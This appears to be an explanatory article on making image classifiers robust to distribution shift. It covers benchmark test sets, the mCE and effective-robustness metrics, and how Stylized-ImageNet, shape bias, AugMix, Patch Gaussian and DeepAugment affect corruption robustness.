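# Data augmentation, architecture choice and contrastive pre-training as routes to more robust vision models

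## What a robust vision model is and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "teapot" or "golden retriever". Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A classifier is robust to the extent that it stays accurate on pictures that differ from those it learned from, for example because the camera is out of focus, snow is falling, a chair lies on its side, or a dog is drawn as a cartoon. Researchers call such a difference between training and test images a distribution shift. Test images are in-distribution if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution if they do not.

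Classifiers routinely face shifts in practical use. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) gives the example of medical imaging, where images vary with the patients, the imaging protocol and the equipment. Researchers have tried three broad remedies: altering the training images, changing the design of the network, and pre-training it on a large dataset with a contrastive objective.

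### Why a held-out test is not enough

A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the network gives each image one score per category, a loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The developers then test the network on held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training. The usual source is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with more than a million images for training and 50,000 that researchers use for testing. The usual measure of performance is top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring category is the correct one.

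The held-out score is used to estimate the model's error over all the images that the source could have supplied, which nobody can measure directly. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that if the test images are a random sample from a distribution D, and the developers did not tune the model on them, then the error on the sample is close to the error on D. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. This guarantee applies only to D. Some theorems bound the gap between accuracy on D and accuracy on another distribution D′ by a distance between the two distributions, but Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy on the Line* that these bounds allow a wide range of outcomes unless D and D′ are very close.

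Recht and colleagues then tried to make a D′ as close to D as they could by rebuilding the ImageNet test set from the same website, Flickr, with photographs from a similar period and the original labelling instructions. The models they tested lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, and each additional point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test images, which developers had used for years to choose between designs, because overfitting should have hurt the newest models most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed that they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. The size of the drop is in dispute. Engstrom and colleagues found statistical biases in how the new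 set was built, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) gives their corrected estimate of the drop as 3.6%.

Miller and colleagues trained many networks to detect tumour tissue in pathology slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Among networks that all scored 95% on held-out slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so the held-out score did not predict which networks would fail.

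### Three remedies

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images that keep their original labels. A blurred teapot is still a teapot, so blur is a nuisance transformation, meaning one that changes the pixels but not the correct answer. When a network is trained on sharp and blurred teapots with the same label, its loss increases if blur changes its answer. Training therefore pushes it towards invariance, meaning that its output stays the same when a given transformation is applied to its input. Random cropping and mirroring are standard practice, and more ambitious schemes render photographs in the style of artworks or chain several random operations together. The obvious weakness is that augmentation may not help with transformations left out of training. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*,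 recount earlier work in which extra training on one type of blur did not make networks robust to other blurs.

The second remedy is to change the architecture. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it detects the same local patterns at every position. ResNet-50, a common baseline in robustness experiments, is a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of each block to its output. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from every patch with information from every other, however far apart they are. These designs differ in inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from a model's design or training procedure rather than from the data. Convolution, for example, favours local patterns. In its ideal form it is also equivariant to displacement, which means that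 when an object moves across the image, the network's internal representation of it shifts correspondingly. Inductive bias can help, but *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) lists the inductive bias of an architecture or learning algorithm among the causes of failure under shift.

Contrastive pre-training, the third remedy, changes what the network learns before it is applied to the target task, usually from a much larger collection of images. The network turns each item into a list of numbers, its representation, and training makes the representations of matching pairs more similar and those of non-matching pairs less similar. A matching pair may be two altered copies of one photograph. In CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, it is an image and its caption. A CLIP model can then perform zero-shot classification, which means comparing an image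 with written class names and picking the closest, without labelled examples of the task. Developers who have labelled examples can train a linear classifier on top of the frozen network (a linear probe) or continue training the network itself on the target task (fine-tuning). Large collections also create the problem of domain contamination. If the collection already includes drawings, a test on drawings no longer measures how well the model handles an unfamiliar kind of image.

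### Corruptions, natural shifts, spurious features and attacks

Common corruptions are synthetic degradations, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, that software applies to existing test images, so the experimenter knows exactly what changed and by how much. Natural shifts come from collecting new images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines a shift as natural if the test set consists only of unmodified images, and synthetic if existing images were altered to test robustness. Natural shifts are closer to what a classifier encounters in use, but lighting, scene composition and object type may all change together, and the change can't be described by a formula.

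Shifts do damage partly because models rely on spurious features, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, use the example of sea turtles and tortoises. People photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can separate the two by the background instead of the shell or feet. The training loss doesn't discourage this, because the background does predict the label in the training data. The shortcut fails when a tortoise is photographed in water. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, examined tens of thousands of misclassified photographs and found many such associations, including snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds.

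An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference from corruptions in terms of averages and worst cases. Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its label and c for a corruption. Corruption robustness is the accuracy that one can expect over corruptions c as they occur in the world:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

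Adversarial robustness is the accuracy under the most damaging change δ within a small budget b:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

Adversarial robustness has a large literature of attacks and defences to itself, and it matters for distribution shift only where an experiment measured both.

### The standard test sets

Six test sets recur in the experiments. All of them suit classifiers that learned ImageNet's categories.

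| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes | Difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 75 corrupted versions | 1,000 | Synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, collected by the original recipe |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs on which ResNet-50 fails |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
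| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 (of 313 in the set) | Household objects in random poses, rooms and viewpoints |

ImageNetV2 is the replication by Recht and colleagues. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's own test images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital distortions (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich asked others not to train on these corruptions, since the benchmark should measure how a model handles degradations absent from its training data.

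For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and removed every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. For dragonflies, for example, they started with 81,413 pictures. The filter left 8,925, a cap on repeated confusions between the same two classes cut these to 1,452, and they picked 80 of those by hand. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on the finished set, while ordinary classifiers reach about 90% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Part of the set's difficulty comes from the choice of ResNet-50 as the filter. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, whereas above that level each further percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight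 on ImageNet-A.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test models on images that aren't photographs. ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as drawings, paintings and sculptures, which ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude. Hendrycks and colleagues collected them mainly from Flickr, with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", and had both paid workers and graduate students check them. In their 2020 tests, ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch from Google searches for "sketch of" each class name and deleted the wrong results by hand. When this left a class short of the target of 50 images, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly.

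Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to test models on varied backgrounds and poses. They paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which of four rooms to use, how to turn the object and which of three viewpoints to photograph it from. About half of the 95,824 photographs passed checking. The licence forbids tuning models on them. Six networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 ObjectNet images in the classes shared with ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises Barbu and colleagues for running their models on cluttered scenes with several objects instead of on the labelled object alone, which mixes up recognising an object with finding it. Taori and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which Borji also questioned the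 label quality, but still found a substantial drop after allowing for these doubts.

### Mean corruption error

On ImageNet-C a plain average of the error rates would let the hardest corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet. Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The Corruption Error for c is

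$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors, usually as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. An invented benchmark with only two corruptions shows the arithmetic:

| Corruption | AlexNet's errors, severities 1–5 (%) | New model's errors (%) | Corruption Error |
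|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 (sum 400) | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 (sum 300) | 300/400 = 75% |
| Fog | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 (sum 300) | 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 (sum 150) | 150/300 = 50% |

The mCE is (75 + 50)/2 = 62.5%. Because AlexNet has a lower error rate under fog than under noise in this example, reducing the evaluated model's error by one point under fog lowers the mCE more than the same reduction under noise.

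A model can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on all images, including clean ones. Relative mCE accounts for this by subtracting each model's error on clean images before dividing the new model's error by AlexNet's. Suppose that AlexNet gets 40% of clean images wrong and the new model 20%. Summed over five severities, noise adds 200 points of error to both the new model (300 − 5 × 20) and AlexNet (400 − 5 × 40), a ratio of 100%, so the new model degrades as much as AlexNet under noise. Fog adds 50 points to the new model and 100 to AlexNet, a ratio of 50%. The relative mCE is the mean of the two ratios, 75%.

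In 2019 ResNet-50 had an error of 23.9% on clean images and an mCE of 76.7, a large improvement on AlexNet, whose clean error was 43.5%. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich saw negligible change in robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets, and if anything a decline. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for the benchmark, so a small difference in mCE between papers may come from the images and not from the model.

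### Effective robustness

Effective robustness deals with the same confusion on any pair of test sets. Taori and colleagues introduced it in a study of 204 ImageNet models. It is the accuracy that a model achieves on shifted data beyond what its in-distribution accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is a curve that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. The curve is fitted only to standard models, those with no special robustness training and no data beyond ImageNet. Each accuracy p is converted to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and a straight line fitted to the converted points gives the predictions. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so a rise from 90 to 95% counts as 0.75 units and a rise from 50 to 55% as only 0.20. This fits the experience that accuracy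 is harder to improve when it is already high.

Suppose, omitting the logit transform for simplicity, that standard models lie on the line β(x) = 1.2x − 27. A model with 70% accuracy on the original test set should then reach 57% on the shifted one.

| Model | Original (%) | Shifted (%) | Predicted by β (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard | 70 | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| B, standard but larger | 80 | 69 | 69 | 0 |
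| C, like A with mild augmentation | 70 | 62 | 57 | +5 |
| D, like A with harsh augmentation | 60 | 50 | 45 | +5 |

Model B beats model A by 12 points on the shifted images but has gained no effective robustness, because any standard model with 80% accuracy on the original test would do as well. C has gained some, although B still classifies more shifted images correctly. D has the same effective robustness as C but is less accurate than A on both tests. To catch cases like D, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention brings. It is +5 points for C and −7 for D. They say a useful intervention should score above zero on both measures.

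B has real counterparts. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues measured 44.0% accuracy for AlexNet and 72.2% for PNASNet, one of the best networks of 2018. That is a gain of 28 points on shifted data, yet Taori and colleagues put the effective robustness of the two at only −0.28 and 0.21 points. Six years of better architectures had raised accuracy on shifted data by about as much as the gain in standard accuracy predicted.

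Adding more data of the same kind also moves models along the line. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, using from 1% to 80% of the training set. They also varied training length and optimiser settings. Every change shifted models along one line, with an R² of 0.99. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) states that, on common natural shifts, enlarging the training set without changing its distribution does not alter effective robustness. If a model is well above the line, the cause must therefore be something else, such as a different kind of data or way of learning.

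The measure depends on which test set supplies the in-distribution accuracy, which became important for CLIP, and it requires a clear trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2 the fit is nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.996 over 219 models in the tests by Miller and colleagues. For the tumour slides there is hardly a trend to fit, and for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise the trend is much looser than for fog. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with many nuisance features can be enough to make the slope negative, so that the models with the best held-out scores do worst on shifted data.

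## Training networks to ignore texture with Stylized-ImageNet

Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the colours and brushwork of a painting. It was designed to stop networks from recognising objects by texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur, bark or brickwork. One network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still ranked the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 70% of images, which suggested that texture alone was often enough to recognise an object. Many researchers had assumed instead that convolutional networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

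### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture came from different categories. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture pictures showed patches of skin or fur for animals, and many bottles side by side for bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that four well-known networks all classified correctly. They then used a style-transfer program to merge object pictures with texture pictures, producing, for example, a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Of the 1,280 resulting images, 80 pair a category with itself, which leaves 1,200 in which shape and texture conflict.

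The score is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here N is the number of answers that match the shape or the texture. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as shape, "elephant" as texture, and "clock" doesn't count.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). Another group of people, told to ignore shape and answer by texture, still leaned towards shape.

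### What training on stylized images did

To build the training set, Geirhos and colleagues used a fast style-transfer method called adaptive instance normalisation. An encoder network turns a photograph into a stack of feature maps, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs and how strongly. Write c for one such map, s for the corresponding map of a painting, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation over all positions in a map. The method replaces c with

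$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c - \mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

and a decoder turns the altered maps back into an image. The means and standard deviations describe how much of each pattern the image contains, which roughly amounts to its texture. The arrangement of high and low values within a map, which carries the outlines, stays the same. Each ImageNet photograph received the style of one painting, picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The cue-conflict images came from a different, slower technique, so a network could not do well on them just by getting used to the artefacts of one program.

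The network restricted to 9-by-9 patches dropped from 70% to 10% top-five accuracy when it was trained and tested on stylized images, which confirms that stylization removed most of the local cues. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79% on the same task. Training on stylized images raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The table gives its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and its corruption errors (lower is better) on ImageNet-C.

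| ResNet-50's training images | Clean top-1 accuracy (%) | mCE | Gaussian noise error | Defocus blur error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |

Joint training lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which was in the training data, but reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Further training on ordinary photographs recovered that accuracy but lost more than half of the robustness gain. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain to the use of shape, since noise, rain and snow disturb local texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable.

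The paper's results only partly fit this. Training on stylized images alone produced the 81% shape bias, but that network's mCE was no better than the ordinary network's, and its error under blur was much worse. However, its clean accuracy was 16 points lower, so an equal mCE means that corruption reduced its accuracy by less. The large improvement came from adding stylized images to ordinary ones, and any useful augmentation might produce such an improvement.

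### Does shape bias cause robustness?

Training on Stylized-ImageNet makes texture useless as a cue and also shows the network a much wider variety of appearances. If the variety is what improves robustness, shape bias could be a side effect.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) investigated the source of texture bias in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They found that convolutional networks have no inherent difficulty learning shape. Networks trained on large letters made up of small copies of another letter learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Much of the bias came from random cropping, a routine step in ImageNet training that may keep as little as 8% of a picture and so often cuts away the object's outline. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with central crops, although central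 crops also lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 6 points.

When applied to half of the training images, colour distortion raised shape bias to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and noise to 30.7%, while rotation by quarter turns had no effect. Hermann and colleagues then combined the alterations that raised it, took less aggressive crops and trained for longer, which brought shape bias to 62.2% without any images restyled to look like paintings. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

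Colour distortion alone added 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained in sketch accuracy but raised shape bias by only 6 points. The last three steps (larger crops, more frequent alterations and longer training) raised shape bias by another 26 points but sketch accuracy by only 0.7. If higher shape bias caused the improvement on sketches, the two should have risen together.

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated shape from style directly. The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes, an 18-layer ResNet, and training images that contained outlines, painted styles or both. One kind, the edge map, is a black-and-white drawing of a photograph's contours without its texture. Each network except the baseline learned from one kind of altered image and then from a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs.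 All of them classified about 87% of clean images correctly. The middle columns count answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and the last column gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
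| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps gave the network more shape bias than training on stylized photographs, but it did not make the network more robust. The most robust network had fairly low shape bias. Every network trained with style transfer was more robust than every network trained without it, and styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization is a strong augmentation and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

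The comparison isn't perfectly even, because stylized photographs carried full weight in the mixed stage of training, while edge maps carried a hundredth of the weight of photographs. A higher weight for edge maps reduced accuracy on clean images. The edge-map network may therefore have had less chance to become robust. It still kept its strong shape bias, which shows that a network can have this bias without being robust.

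A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks already contain much of what they need to handle corrupted images. Mummadi and colleagues froze a network trained on photographs and used blurred images to adjust only the scaling and shifting parameters of its normalisation layers. Accuracy under blur rose from 43% to 77%. The network was tuned on the same corruption it was tested on, so this method doesn't prepare networks for unknown corruptions. But the features needed to recognise blurred images must already have been in the network, with too little weight.

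Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, asked whether shape bias predicts performance across many training methods. They compared 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without outside data, so neither architecture nor extra images could explain the differences. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ImageNet and similar test sets. When networks trained against adversarial attacks were excluded, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on corrupted images and a moderate one with accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylized pictures. The moderate correlation is partly circular, because one of those three tests was Stylized-ImageNet itself. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on the same three tests peaked at a shape bias near 50%.

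### Doubts about the test, and scores of large models

Later work also questions whether the cue-conflict images measure what they should. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the image. They also note that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the concern about backgrounds. Across 86 networks, masking the background texture consistently raised the scores, by about as much as stylized training raises them on the original images.

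Burgert and colleagues tested networks by removing one cue at a time. When they smoothed out texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that such networks depend on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. But by their own measurements the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, so the 80% figure probably understates how much texture matters. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images.

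The shape-bias formula doesn't measure how often a model recognises either shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate this flaw with two models in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. One recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, and the other recognises 80% and 20%, but both have a shape bias of 80%. When Kim and colleagues let ordinary convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks recognised the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so the ratio was based on a minority of their answers. Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each on its own.

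Subject to that caution, large pre-trained models have much higher shape bias than the networks of 2018. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 0.87 for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and 0.60 for a large open version of CLIP. Imagen, an image generator that researchers turned into a classifier, scores 0.99, slightly above the human score of 0.96. But Imagen is the least accurate of the three on the accompanying set of distorted images, at 71%, compared with 80% for ViT-22B and 78% for the CLIP model.

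Wolff and colleagues attribute Imagen's shape-bias score to the model shrinking its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. When they blurred the test images for the CLIP model, without retraining it, its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 and its accuracy on distorted images fell from 78% to 72%. Some loss was to be expected because blurring removes useful detail, but a score that changes this much without any learning is a poor guide to how robust a model is. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that, in models that answer questions about images in words, changing the prompt shifted the bias towards shape or texture without much effect on accuracy.

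The original claim holds only in part. Adding stylized images to ordinary ones makes a network more robust to common corruptions, and ImageNet training with standard crops favours local cues over the overall outline. But the evidence suggests that shape bias is not the cause of corruption robustness. Shape bias may still help with drawings and other renditions, where familiar textures are missing, though the evidence for this is correlational.

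### Style transfer on generated images

Style transfer has remained useful as an augmentation. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, apply it to images generated by a diffusion model. Their training batches mix real and generated images, and a random share of each receives the style of one of 1,000 paintings. Unlike Geirhos and colleagues, who stylized each photograph once, they draw new styles throughout training. They also use TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change to each image, such as a rotation or a shift in colour.

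The tests used three datasets of small images with ImageNet-C-style corruptions. The method reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C, although the results table gives 50.15% for the last. NoisyMix, the previous best method, scored 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% after equally long training. The wide margin on TinyImageNet-C is weaker evidence for the method because the generator was trained on the full ImageNet at low resolution, and so brought in information from a much larger dataset.

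Experiments with the ingredients switched on and off show how much each contributes:

| Training | CIFAR-100-C (%) | TinyImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| Style transfer | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.1 | 44.4 |
| Generated images and TrivialAugment | 67.1 | 45.6 |
| All three | 71.6 | 48.0 |

TrivialAugment, which is not designed to remove texture, helps more than style transfer, and combining the two helps more than either alone. This would be expected if the benefit comes from variety. Siedel and colleagues favor an explanation based on shape, in which generated images have good outlines but flawed textures, and stylization replaces those textures. Consistent with this, their best settings for CIFAR stylized generated images more often than real ones. But the gain from adding style transfer to TrivialAugment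 was about the same with generated images as without them on CIFAR-100-C (4.5 and 4.2 points), and smaller with them on TinyImageNet-C (2.4 and 5.0 points).

Some other augmentations did not combine well with the three. Combining Random Erasing, which blanks out part of an image, with added noise raised corruption accuracy by another 1.0 point on CIFAR-10-C and 2.2 on CIFAR-100-C but lowered it by 0.8 on TinyImageNet-C. Noise in the network's internal features made little difference. Mixup and CutMix, which combine two images and their labels, lowered corruption accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 2.7 points. A loss term that penalises different predictions for altered copies of the same image lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C, even though it tripled the number of images per training step. Style transfer also made each pass through the training data take about 2.6 times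 as long as in basic training.

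## AugMix, DeepAugment and the test with unfamiliar corruptions

AugMix makes training images more varied by rotating them, reducing their number of colours and applying other operations much simpler than style transfer. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed AugMix to help networks cope with corruptions not seen in training, so they left out every operation that matched a corruption in ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast and brightness, noise and blur.

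### How AugMix alters an image

Nine operations remained. Five are geometric, such as rotation and translation, and four change pixel values, such as posterising (reducing the number of colour levels) and solarising (inverting the bright pixels). The program then makes an altered image as follows:

1. It builds three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, and runs the original image through each chain separately.
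2. It draws three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to 1, and uses them to average the three results pixel by pixel.
3. It draws another random number m between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

By default, every set of weights is equally likely (a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1), and so is every value of m.

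For example, a photograph of a teapot might go through three chains. The first rotates it by 12 degrees and posterises it, the second shifts it to the left, and the third shears and solarises it. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m is 0.4. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the original has a brightness of 180, 90 and 40 after the three chains. The weighted average of these values is 125, and the blended pixel is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 125 = 155. The resulting image shows the teapot with faint, displaced copies of itself. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, and the blending limits this damage while keeping the variety.

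The other half of AugMix is a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different answers to versions of the same image. For each training image the program makes two altered versions. The network assigns a probability to every class for each version, which gives three lists of probabilities, $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With y for the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary classification loss, the total loss is

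$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}}; p_1; p_2)$$

where λ sets the weight of the consistency term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average distance of the three lists from their mean M:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \text{KL}[p_1\|M] + \text{KL}[p_2\|M]\big), \quad \text{KL}[p\|M] = \sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}$$

Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "teapot" a probability of 0.9 for the original image and 0.7 and 0.5 for the altered versions. The mean probability is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and the divergence is their average, 0.068. It would be zero if all three probabilities were equal. Only the original image enters the classification loss, so the altered versions affect training only through the consistency term.

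AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. AutoAugment, a set of augmentation rules chosen by automated search, reached an mCE of 72.7 with equally long training and without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions. When Hendrycks and colleagues added stylized images to AugMix, the mCE fell further, to 64.9, but the clean error rose to 25.2%.

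They also measured the contribution of each ingredient, using a Wide ResNet on the CIFAR datasets.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed chains, consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random augmentation chains alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points AugMix gains on CIFAR-10-C. Adding Mixup to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing isn't always better.

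### Patch Gaussian and DeepAugment

Patch Gaussian adds random noise to the pixels inside a randomly placed square. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, designed it as a compromise between Cutout and adding noise to the whole image. Cutout, which blanks out a square, tends to raise clean accuracy but not robustness, while noise over the whole image makes a network more robust to noise but usually less accurate on clean images. Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4, but also lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Part of the mCE gain comes from training on one of the test corruptions, since ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise. When the three noise corruptions were excluded from the mCE, it fell by less, from 76.3 to 73.6.

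DeepAugment uses neural networks to produce distortions that nobody designed by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues published it in the same paper as ImageNet-R. They used two networks: EDSR, which increases an image's resolution, and CAE, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. The output normally looks much like the input, but DeepAugment distorts it by altering the network while it processes the image. It may set weights to zero, reverse their signs or transpose them, and it makes similar changes to the signals passing between layers. The object in the image is still recognisable, but its appearance changes in unpredictable ways. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the ImageNet training set through each network, saved the two distorted copies, and trained a classifier on these together with the originals.

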